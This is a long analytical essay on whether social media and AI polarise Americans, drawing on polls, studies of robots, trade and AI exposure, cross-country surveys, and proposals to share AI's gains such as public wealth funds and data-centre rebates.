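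These objections are fair, but they could be used to explain away any null result, so evidence about whole populations is a useful check. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combined eight measures of polarisation and found that it had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who used the internet far more. In an earlier version with nine measures, Quartz reported, the index rose between 1996 and 2012 by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among adults under 40. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by the same three economists, compared twelve rich countries over four decades. Dislike between parties rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five countries and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden, although the internet had spread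 in all twelve.

Gentzkow accepts that young people may pass their polarisation on to older people, directly or through television. In a summary for the Cato Institute, he and his co-authors argue that this indirect effect would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. In the example above, it is four times as large. The comparison between countries makes such a large indirect effect less plausible, because German politicians and journalists read Twitter too. Still, the age figures in the earlier version stop in 2012, before social media had become a main channel for political campaigns.

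Other researchers are more worried. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that most studies link heavy use to greater polarisation. Many of these studies show only correlation, though, and people who care intensely about politics probably spend more time reading about it online.

Social media probably polarises people somewhat, mainly those who see a lot of hostile political content. The direct effect on a typical user is small. The main gap in the evidence is the size of the indirect effect through politicians and the press, which nobody has measured.

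### From admiration to distrust

Americans clearly turned against social media companies, but it is much less clear that social media divided Americans. In 2011, journalists credited Facebook and Twitter with helping protesters bring down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt. Facebook went public in May 2012 at a value of about $104 billion, which made its young founder, Mark Zuckerberg, one of the richest people in the world. In 2015, 71% of Americans still said that technology companies had a positive effect on the country.

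By the summer of 2019 the figure had fallen to 50%, and the share who saw a negative effect had nearly doubled, to 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*. UPI (2019) linked the fall to scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The share with a positive view fell from 72% to 44% among Republicans but only to 54% among Democrats, who must have started at about the same level, although Pew described the declines as similar in both parties.

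The pollsters' questions concern "technology companies", which include Apple and Microsoft as well as Facebook, so they measure feelings about social media only roughly. They do show which party thinks better of the industry:

| Survey | Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2019 | Technology companies have a positive effect | 44% | 54% |
| Pew, August 2021 | The same, in a separate series | 38% | 63% |
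| Gallup, June 2026 | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies | 29% | 13% |

The 2021 figures come from Hedgeye's *NewsWire* (2021), an investment research firm's summary of Pew's survey. Gallup asked a stricter question, so its lower percentages don't by themselves mean that opinion got worse after 2021. But on that same question, overall confidence fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). Confidence in many other institutions also fell, but confidence in big business hardly changed, from 19% to 17%.

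### Opposite complaints about the same companies

Republicans and Democrats objected to different things. Many Republicans believed the platforms silenced conservatives. In a Pew survey reported in the Benton Institute's *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies*, 43% of Americans thought the big technology firms favoured liberal views over conservative ones, and 72% thought it likely that platforms censored political opinions they disliked. Republicans were especially likely to believe both. When Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, after his supporters stormed the Capitol, many Republicans saw this as confirmation.

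However, Twitter's own study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), found that the site's algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The study used an experiment in which the company had kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed. But the experiment did not cover the removal of posts and accounts, which was the Republicans' main complaint.

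Democrats complained that the companies removed too little content, allowing lies about elections and vaccines to spread, and profited from the attention. The Benton Institute's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* reports that 78% of the 10,133 adults in a February 2024 Pew survey thought social media companies had too much political power, up from 72% in 2020, with most of the rise among Democrats. Most Republicans still believed that the big technology companies leaned towards liberals.

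Those answers came sixteen months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, reinstated many banned accounts and began to cut its moderation. Zuckerberg followed in January 2025, ending Facebook's fact-checking programme in the United States shortly before he attended Trump's inauguration. Republicans had largely got what they asked for, and they now have more confidence in the industry than Democrats do. The parties changed places although the companies were, if anything, richer than before. Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), a June poll of 541 voters for an advocacy group, put Zuckerberg at 15% favourable and 74% unfavourable, so most Republicans clearly still did not view him favourably.

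Republicans and Democrats were both hostile to the social media companies, but they took little common action. In 2021 Republican-governed Texas and Florida passed laws limiting what platforms could remove, while Democrats in Congress were pressing the platforms to remove more, so no single law on speech could satisfy both parties. They agreed more easily on protecting children. In July 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3, although the House did not vote on it that year.

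### Use stayed high

Distrust did little to drive people away from social media. In 2005 only 8% of American internet users were on a social network, according to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*. By 2021, 69% of adults used Facebook, about the same share as before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the share has stayed near 70% since. People aged 18 to 34 belong to the generations that grew up on these services, yet 56% of them told Gallup they had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of people aged 55 and over.

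Continued use is weak evidence that people are satisfied. Someone who quits Facebook on their own loses touch with friends who stay, so many people might prefer that everyone left but not want to go first. Habit matters too, since people in the 2018 experiment who had spent four weeks away used Facebook much less afterwards and asked for less money to give it up. In a 2019 draft, Allcott, Braghieri and their co-authors called the consumer surplus from Facebook large and any bias in people's valuations probably minor. In the published version, they are more cautious and suggest that the usual estimates may be too high.

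### How much of the hostility was about money?

Very little of the distrust seems to have been about the companies' wealth alone. Facebook's owners were already very rich in 2015, when seven in ten Americans approved of the technology industry. Democrats tend to distrust big business, but at first they made an exception for technology. In 2019, 17% of them thought large corporations were good for the country, while 54% thought technology companies were, even though these included some of the largest corporations in the world.

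In Gallup's 2026 survey, confidence in large technology companies was 18% among people with household incomes under $50,000 and 20% among those with $100,000 or more. If envy or unfairness were the main cause of distrust, the gap would probably be wider. Echelon Insights asked voters about companies by industry and found that technology companies were far more popular than social media companies, although many of the richest firms would count as technology companies. Data centres and AI were even less popular than social media companies.

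People's own complaints were about harm, privacy and speech. The 2018 scandal was about the misuse of personal data, while more recent anger is about children. In February 2026, when Meta and Google were on trial accused of designing addictive products, Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026) asked 1,000 voters whether the companies should be held accountable. The question described buried research and children as young as four, so the answers are not a reliable measure of opinion. But the campaigners, who wanted to make people as angry as possible, wrote about children's health and left out how much money the companies had made.

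Concentration matters more when it gives companies power. In 2018, 55% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had too much power and influence. In late 2020, 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month. Someone banned from a small website can go elsewhere, but a ban from Facebook cuts them off from most of the people they might want to reach. Republican complaints about censorship and Democratic complaints about what Musk and Zuckerberg allow therefore both depend on there being only a few platforms.

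More recently, complaints about money and power have become harder to separate. In a January 2026 poll reported in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), 49% of voters said Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies. The Harris Poll interprets its results to mean that Democrats now doubt AI companies partly because they fear a few firms will hold too much technological power, though Democrats also fear for their jobs.

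### What carries over to AI

Most AI use, such as asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal, gives people little to argue about and does not expose them to angry supporters of the other party. On Facebook, where about 7% of the typical feed was political, removing a third of the like-minded posts had no measurable effect on people's politics, so a tool with even less political content should have a smaller direct effect. AI can still influence what people read on social media. Piccardi and his colleagues used a language model to find hostile posts, and a platform could use the same method to show fewer or more of them.

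Chatbots answer political questions, so they already face disputes over bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models that he considered "woke". If most people come to get their news from two or three chatbots, each party will want different answers and the owners will be unable to satisfy both, as Facebook was. Gauthier's results suggest the worry about bias is reasonable, since the design of a feed changed some users' opinions within seven weeks without their choosing it.

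The AI companies also inherited a bad reputation. Facebook and Google had about a decade of goodwill before the public turned against them, but ChatGPT was released when confidence in large technology companies was already falling. Meta and Google now make leading AI models themselves, and Musk controls both X and the developer of the Grok chatbot. Some of the hostility that polls now record towards AI companies must therefore predate their AI products.

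Most social media users, like Uber's riders, had no reason to fear for their jobs, but many AI users do. However, people who dislike OpenAI can switch to a rival more easily than they could leave Facebook, because they don't need a particular chatbot to keep in touch with friends. That could make AI companies more careful about their reputations than Facebook was, unless employers and schools choose which chatbot people use.

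The parties have switched sides before, so it is also risky to treat today's partisan gap over AI as permanent. They could switch again if a Democratic president became the industry's ally or a famous chatbot began to refuse conservatives' requests.

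## Is the technology the cause, or are wider trends?

Republicans used to be more suspicious than Democrats of both social media and AI, and now Democrats are. These reversals suggest that politics explains part of the division. It doesn't explain all of it, because a party can only take up complaints that people have, and people lose jobs and pay electricity bills whichever way they vote.

AI itself may divide society. It may take work, income or peace and quiet from some people while giving money or convenience to others, so that the two groups come to want different laws and governments. The best support for this comes from research on industrial robots and cheap imports. These hurt some towns far more than others, so researchers could compare how the towns voted afterwards.

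The opposite view is that the divisions already existed. Americans disliked the opposing party, distrusted large companies and doubted their government long before ChatGPT, and they may have fitted AI into those beliefs. People who hold this view can point out that some countries welcome AI models and others don't, even though the same few models are sold in most of the world.

Another view combines the two. AI may cause the grievance, such as a lost job or a higher bill, while politicians decide whom to blame and which party will speak for the people who feel it. That would explain how a complaint shared by people in both parties can become associated with only one of them.

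### Robots, imports and votes

*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) studied how robots affected the 2016 US presidential election. It estimated how fast robots had spread in each local labour market from the area's mix of industries, since car plants buy many robots and hospitals buy few. It then compared these estimates with the change in the Republican vote across 3,108 counties between 2012, when Mitt Romney was the candidate, and 2016, when Donald Trump was.

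The Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county, and by about 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th. Places with many robots also had fewer graduates and more unemployment, which could have helped Trump anyway. The gap shrank to about 0.4 points when Frey and colleagues compared only counties in the same state and allowed for such differences and for Chinese imports.

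One way to get closer to a cause is to predict each area's robots from the industries it had in 1980. A town that made cars in 1980 was likely to get robots in the 2010s whatever else was going wrong there. This method gives a gap of about 0.9 points. A second version, which used the spread of robots in ten European countries, was too imprecise to be informative in the strictest comparison. The 1980 method also has a weakness, because a car town may have moved towards Trump for reasons that go back just as far, such as the decline of its unions.

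Frey and his colleagues also calculated that Michigan would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had grown 10% less. If it had grown 95% less, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have followed, and she would have become president. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so one could say the same of almost any factor that shifted the vote by a point. The calculation therefore adds little to the estimate it is based on.

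In Europe, the same kind of loss seems to have helped parties further to the right. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. If a welder loses his job to a robot and becomes a van driver, his current occupation in a survey doesn't show that loss. The study therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily a machine could do those jobs, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots.

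About 5% of the sample supported radical-right parties. According to a summary by Bocconi University, where the three economists work, people three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for such a party than people a quarter of the way up. In an earlier version, Anelli and his co-authors used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to rule out purely national causes, and found that exposed people were also less satisfied with government and democracy. The estimates still depend on predicting people's jobs from their education and background, which also predict radical-right voting. The finding held when they allowed for traditional values and hostility to immigration, so it is reasonable to think that exposure is a cause, though this is not certain.

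The most informative evidence on polarisation comes from research on trade. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports grew from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made the same goods lost factories. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared places by how exposed their industries were to Chinese imports, counting only the import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export. In the more exposed places, Fox News gained a larger share of viewers, and campaign donations increasingly came from strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing donors. These places also became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, especially very conservative ones.

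The results differed by counties' racial makeup. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where most residents were minorities became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data by race makes a chance result more likely. If the finding holds, though, the same economic loss pushed people in opposite directions depending on which party they already thought was on their side.

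They call their evidence "strong though not definitive", and they don't claim that trade started the polarisation. The parties in Congress had been moving apart since the late 1970s, more than twenty years before the surge in imports. They also cite Feigenbaum and Hall's research on trade votes in Congress, which found that import competition made members from safe Democratic and safe Republican districts more protectionist by about the same amount. The two parties moved together on trade itself, as their supporters have on data centres.

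Hardly any of these voters seem to have turned against the companies that made the robots. Trump's 2016 campaign focused on Chinese imports and Mexican immigrants and said little about machines. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu showing that workers blame trade and immigration, rather than automation, for their insecurity. The critics of AI say that uneven gains lead to anger at the firms, which then divides society. With robots, society seems to have divided without that anger.

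### How people exposed to AI vote

AI affects different workers than robots did, so it may not shift votes the same way. Robots replaced factory workers without degrees, whereas language models do the tasks of programmers, marketers and office staff, who tend to live in cities and vote for the left. Several studies compare people's exposure to AI with how they vote. Antoniades and colleagues studied American counties, as did Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) in *The political geography of AI exposure*. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers western Europe, and *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries.

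| Study | What counts as exposure | Who does better where exposure is high |
|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues | Share of job vacancies that ask for AI skills | Democrats, between 2020 and 2024 |
| Muro and colleagues | How much people already use Claude for the tasks in local jobs | Democrats, in 2024 |
| *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* | AI's overlap with a person's occupation | The mainstream right, at the expense of the left and the populist right |
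| *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* | Overlap between AI patents and the tasks in a job | The radical right |

Muro and his colleagues found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, including Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle's King County. These places were Democratic long before AI, and Muro and his colleagues call the link a correlation that comes from where office workers live. Employed Democrats worry more than employed Republicans about losing work to AI. The county findings suggest that this gap is partly economic, since Democrats on average live where jobs are more exposed.

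Earlier polls are evidence against that explanation. Democrats also held most of the exposed office jobs in 2023, yet Republicans were more worried about AI at the time. The location of those jobs had changed little by 2026, so it can't explain the reversal, although falling recruitment in them might explain part of it.

Antoniades and colleagues make the stronger claim that voters rewarded the party in the White House, then the Democrats, for an AI boom. They treat the release of ChatGPT as a surprise that created more AI jobs in some counties than in others, depending on which occupations each county already had. A county with one standard deviation more growth in AI vacancies gave the Democrats an extra 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. Moderates accounted for most of the change, and they also reported a better local economy.

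An effect of 3.4 points is suspiciously large, since the Democrats' share of the national vote fell by about three points in that period. Well-educated places got the AI jobs and also moved less towards Trump than other places. Antoniades and colleagues adjust for local economic changes, robots and trade, but it is hard to separate AI jobs completely from everything else graduates bring to a county. They also have only one election held under a Democratic government, so they can't tell whether AI jobs help the left or whoever is in power. If AI jobs help whoever is in power, the same boom should have helped Republicans in 2026, but that election went against them.

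The two European studies contradict each other on the radical right. The 26-country study uses survey rounds from 2016 to 2022, mostly before anyone had used ChatGPT. Its patent-based measure therefore captures what AI might do to a job, and the people in those jobs had little reason to vote on it. The study traces the link with the radical right to falling trust in politics and to people blaming migrants for changes at work. If that is right, the pattern resembles the one in the robot studies. The other study attributes its result to optimism. Workers whose jobs overlap with AI often expect it to raise their pay, so they see less need for redistribution. Both studies rest mainly on correlations between jobs and votes.

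Optimism of this kind seems to depend on the job. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, compared workers by how exposed they personally felt to AI. Among managers, professionals and skilled tradespeople, those who felt more exposed were less pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. Clerical workers showed no clear pattern. This may be because a chatbot can help managers do more of their work, while it may replace clerks. The result looks a little like the K-shaped country that Hawley describes, though the divide appears in people's expectations and not yet in how they vote.

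Voters may also mind losing work to AI less than losing it to foreigners. PoliSciData's *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing* reports an experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians read about changes in jobs and prices caused by either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad). People preferred AI. Because the researchers varied the scenarios themselves, this is evidence that who or what takes the jobs affects people's views, as well as how many jobs go.

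### The same models in different countries

Countries with similar economies react differently to AI, which suggests that its effects on work don't cause most of the hostility. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. All three countries are rich, and people in all three can use ChatGPT.

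Trust in government is an obvious possible explanation for why people in some countries worry more about AI than others. In the same survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, while only 22% of Greeks did, and Greeks were among the most worried. Expectations of growth may also matter, since people who have seen living standards double may reasonably expect new technology to help too. The two explanations are difficult to separate with only 25 countries, because people tend to trust their governments where incomes have risen quickly. The figures show only that worry and distrust often go together.

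South Korea is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentration is the cause. A few family-controlled conglomerates dominate its economy, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make much of the memory that AI chips need. AI's gains there are highly concentrated, but few Koreans told Pew they were worried about AI. Perhaps they see the gains as their country's own, as most Italians can't. Pew asked about the technology, though, not the companies behind it, so Koreans may be relaxed about AI and still resent Samsung.

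In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI regulation. A majority in every country leaned towards regulation, most strongly in China, Britain and the United States and least strongly in India and South Africa. Americans worry a lot about AI and Chinese people are among the more cheerful about it, yet they want rules about equally. People can evidently want AI regulated without being hostile to it.

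Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which they showed people pairs of imaginary regulations, randomly varying whether each aimed at safety or innovation, was run by governments or companies, and was national or international. People chose a regulation that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. Whether governments or companies ran the regulation, and whether it was national or international, each affected people's choices about a quarter as much.

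Lundgren and Tallberg also found that neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted whether a person wanted AI regulated, which seems to weaken the idea that older divisions explain everything. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to want it regulated, as were those who knew more about it. The researchers conclude that what people expect from AI matters more than their politics.

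The study pooled its seven countries, so a strong left-right split in America could go undetected if the other six had none. Annenberg's polls suggest that this happened, since Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to want more regulation. The study also compared people only with others in the same country, so it can't show whether trust explains why one country worries more than another. Its experiment does show that a safety goal makes a regulation more popular. But its findings about who supports regulation are correlations, and a general dislike of AI could easily lead someone both to call it risky and to want it regulated.

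People with high education, high income and professional jobs favoured putting safety before innovation, but slightly less strongly than everyone else did. This gap could grow into a social division if professionals kept gaining from AI while others didn't.

Institutions may matter as much as attitudes. Uber offered much the same service in the United States, Germany and Sweden, and Thelen found that courts, unions and tax authorities largely determined what the dispute in each country was about. The equivalent for AI might be whether residents can vote on a data centre. Many American towns hold referendums, so opposition is recorded as a landslide vote. In a country where a national ministry approves data centres, equally strong opposition might never make the news.

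### What politicians can do to opinion

The cleanest way to test the influence of parties would be to show people the same AI policy, tell half that Republicans back it and half that Democrats do, and compare their answers. The nearest large experiment left parties out. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a made-up political statement that promised growth from AI and automation, some read one that warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, and some read a balanced one that combined the two messages. A control group read no statement.

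People knew little about the subject to begin with. Only 24% could say that chatbots work by prediction, and about 12% came close when estimating the number of industrial robots in their country, which most overestimated. But 66% expected AI to reduce employment, and 64% wanted politicians to act. Politicians therefore have plenty of opportunity to tell people what the problem is.

The statements did change what people wanted. The share who wanted politicians to act rose by 6.7 percentage points with the warning and 4.0 with the balanced statement, and fell by 2.6 with the optimistic one. The statements also reduced polarisation, because the warning mainly moved people who had started out positive about AI and the optimistic statement mainly moved those who had started out negative.

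Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign a real petition on Change.org. Almost 45% of the control group said they would sign one, and the optimistic and balanced statements each cut that by about three percentage points. Only about 3% of the whole sample then signed. Olson would have predicted roughly this gap between attitude and action. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why politicians were slow to campaign on AI, since talking about it neither mobilised nor divided people.

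These effects are causal, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. However, the experiment took place before AI was associated with a political party and before data centres became a campaign issue. The result fits the view that arguments about AI don't divide people until someone links them to a party, but it can't prove that, because no participant saw a party label.

Outside experiments, supporters often agree with their leaders on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Green voters in Germany and Democrats in the United States were the most likely to want AI systems moderated, for example to make them safer or less biased, which matches what those parties' politicians say. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German government survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal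 limits on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. These correlations can't show whether leaders shape their supporters' views, because Greens may have chosen their party because they already wanted governments to control things like AI, and politicians also listen to their voters.

Some local politicians had taken sides before the national parties did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI, checks for bias in hiring software, taxes on companies' use of robots, and government regulation of AI in general. They didn't need guidance on AI from their national parties to reach these positions, because Republicans tend to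 oppose new taxes and regulations on business.

Party cues may also be weaker on AI than on other subjects because AI companies and their investors are now among the best-known donors in American politics. In three survey experiments on other policies, Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found that telling people their party supported a policy moved their opinion towards it, but much less so if they also learned that lobbyists or campaign donors had persuaded the party. A Republican who has read about Musk's donations therefore has a reason to discount Trump's praise of data centres. This could be why Republican opposition to local data centres rose in 2026 although Trump supported them.

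### Seeing AI as a worker or as a patriot

People don't necessarily judge a new technology by its effect on their finances. Autor and colleagues discuss a theory by the economists Gennaioli and Tabellini, in which each voter can identify with an economic class or with a cultural group. Those who identify with a class care most about taxes and redistribution. When a shock such as globalisation makes cultural conflict more prominent, some of them start to identify with a nation or a tradition instead. They then want protection from foreigners and may even want less redistribution, although they have become poorer.

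Suppose a religious woman in Ohio loses her job as a billing clerk to software. If she thinks of herself mainly as a worker, she may want a tax on the companies and money for retraining, as Warren does, and her allies will include non-religious clerks in California. If she thinks of herself mainly as a Christian or an American, she may worry about what chatbots teach children or whether China will build better ones, and her allies will be other conservatives, including some who own AI shares. The same job loss would produce a class division that cuts across both parties in the first case, and deepen the existing division between the parties in the second.

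Hawley appeals to both identities. He defends "the working man", a class appeal, and he published his essay in a religious magazine and argues from an American covenant. That may help him reach people who wouldn't respond to Warren's version of the complaint, but it makes it harder to tell from polls which part of his message they agree with.

Siyu Wang of Villanova University has designed an experiment to separate the effect of AI from that of wider trends. The registered plan, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), is to recruit 600 to 800 people online between August and the start of November 2026. Participants will first report what they expect AI to do. They will then be randomly assigned to reflect on experiences they share with an economic group, to reflect on experiences they share with a cultural group, or to skip this step. Finally, everyone will answer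 questions on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divide 100 dollars among four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems.

If people judge AI through whichever identity is on their minds, those who have just thought about their class should give more to causes such as retraining, and those who have just thought about their culture should give more to the other causes. That result would show that a politician can change what people want done about AI without changing how AI affects them. The registry entry lists no results.

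The trial may be too small to settle the matter. Wang calculates that it can reliably detect a difference between the two identity groups' responses only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. By comparison, four weeks away from Facebook changed issue polarisation by a tenth of a standard deviation. A few minutes of reflection could have a real effect that the trial would miss, so a finding of no effect would mean little. The planned dates also fell during an election campaign full of advertisements about data centres, which may have put an identity in participants' minds before they began.

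### The order of events

Polls since 2021 offer a rough test of these explanations, because each implies a different order of events. If AI causes the division, opinion should change after people lose something. If the parties cause it, opinion should change when their leaders take sides. If the division reflects older ones, it should have been visible from the start.

The first big change was the jump in concern about AI in the months after ChatGPT came out. Few people had lost anything to a chatbot by then, and no national party had a clear position. Concern had risen by similar amounts in both parties since 2021, so AI had worried people without widening the gap between the parties. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and singled out experience with ChatGPT, trust in science, caution about innovation and gender,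 but not party, as the factors most closely linked to concern.

The partisan gap in distrust of the companies opened between 2024 and early 2026, when Trump returned to office with the industry's leaders beside him. Republicans' distrust fell while costs rose, which is the best evidence that politicians, not the technology, created the gap.

Other changes in opinion do follow the effects of AI. Concern among people under 30 rose as employers hired fewer of them in occupations exposed to AI, and opposition to local data centres grew in 2026, when more projects and higher bills were in the news. Neither change followed party lines, so AI's visible effects seem to draw critics from both parties.

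Old divisions explain the positions people ended up with better than they explain when those positions changed. The disagreement among local officials in 2022 and 2023 looks just like older arguments about regulation, and trust in technology companies had been falling since 2015. But beliefs held for decades can't by themselves explain a reversal that took two years. The most likely new cause is Trump's alliance with the companies.

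The dates best fit a mixed explanation, in which AI's costs made people in both parties more hostile and the alliance between the president and the industry made Democrats more hostile than Republicans. But this explanation relies on one country and one change of government. New models, higher electricity charges, weaker hiring and Trump's second term all arrived within about two years, so a poll taken once or twice a year can't separate their effects. The next change of power will help a little, because from January 2027 Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president. If Democrats' trust in the government to regulate AI then recovers but their distrust of the companies doesn't, party control of government will explain less of that distrust.

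## Would sharing the gains reduce hostility?

If the concentration of AI's gains makes people hostile to the companies, spreading the gains should make them less hostile. Trump predicted in June 2026 that if Americans could benefit from AI's success, they would "like it better" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Politicians of several kinds and the AI companies have proposed ways to share the gains, but nobody has yet tried one on a national scale.

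### How the proposals would work

The most ambitious plan comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who usually votes with the Democrats (not the Sanders who writes with Schneier). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares instead of cash. He argues that the companies built their models from books, songs and code that millions of people created, so the public should share in the wealth, as Alaskans share in their state's oil money through a yearly dividend.

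Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund that held the shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, projects an annual dividend of 5%. That would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

The companies would first need the money to share. Fortune (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable. Paying all shareholders the same dividend would cost the companies $700 billion a year, more than six times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in over the summer. The bill also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics, and some of those businesses are profitable. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this broad definition includes an enormous number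 of companies.

AI companies prefer milder versions. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI and the wider economy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admits in the same document that the gains may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company offered 1 to 5% of its shares to start the fund, at most a tenth of what Sanders wants.

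Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a basic income paid for by taxes on AI firms. One form of tax would apply only to exceptional profits. If a company invests $10 billion and could have earned 10% elsewhere, its first $1 billion of profit is free of the extra tax, and the government takes a share of the rest. Companies that lose money pay nothing. But it is hard to decide what return is normal for such a risky investment, and large companies are good at moving profits abroad.

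Other proposals concern data centres, whose operators have voluntarily pledged to protect other customers' electricity bills. Meta, for example, plans to fund seven gas power stations for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana and has agreed to pay for 240 miles of power lines, according to The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers*.

Household bills may still rise if data centres pay only for the power lines they need. The wholesale price of electricity roughly follows the cost of the most expensive power station running at the time, so a data centre that pays for its own connection can still raise everyone's price by bringing older, more expensive stations into use. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) concludes that this effect is larger than the cost of reinforcing the grid. Building new power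 stations, as Meta plans to do, addresses this effect better.

Local benefit agreements are contracts in which a developer promises a town something in return for its approval. Communities in Georgia asked for job training, faster broadband, green space and better drainage, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026).

### Spreading use instead of money

An essay in City Journal, a conservative magazine, argues that redistribution is the wrong place to start, because a country can't redistribute wealth it hasn't yet produced. It recommends "diffusionism", which means spreading AI as widely as possible so that ordinary people and small firms can do what once took a team of specialists. In one study it cites, an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 14% more issues per hour, and the least experienced resolved 34% more.

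The essay also adds up the coalition's potential votes, using seven "tribes" that Echelon Insights found in its polling. Two that like AI make up 13% and 17% of voters. Adding the Center-Left Abundance tribe, which is 12% of voters and slightly negative about AI, would bring the total to 42%. To pass 50%, the coalition would need every voter in these three tribes and almost half of the Passive Youth, who are 18% of voters.

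Experience since 2024 suggests it would be difficult to reduce hostility by spreading AI's benefits. Young adults already use chatbots far more than older people, but their concern has risen the most of any age group. The productivity study followed people who had jobs, and an employer whose novices work a third faster may hire fewer of them. In San Francisco, support for driverless taxis grew with use, which is some evidence that wider use reduces hostility, though few of the passengers had jobs at stake.

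### What people say they would accept

In a national survey, the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 2,642 adults who did not support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than a million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, which the builder of a multi-billion-dollar campus could probably afford.

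A rebate set at the median price would win over only about half of the people who weren't already supporters, because the other half named a higher price. The question was also hypothetical, so people had no reason to name their lowest price and didn't have to keep their word. Among households earning over $150,000, the median price was $50,000, so the same rebate would work best on poorer residents.

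*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports an experiment by the same institute on why people object. The institute randomly assigned 809 adults to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within ten miles of home. People liked warehouses best and expected them to benefit their town most. They expected data centres to benefit it least, and thought data-centre developers the most likely to break promises or hurt a community to get ahead.

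People associate warehouses with Amazon, which is as clear an example of concentrated wealth as any AI company. A third of those asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favourably. So people may accept a very rich company if their town benefits from it. The study assigned respondents at random, but it did not vary the benefits, and warehouses differ from data centres in many other ways. Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, quotes the researcher Maura Austin, who thinks people are "channeling" their resistance to AI into the buildings. If she is right, local benefits such as new broadband won't do much to improve the industry's reputation.

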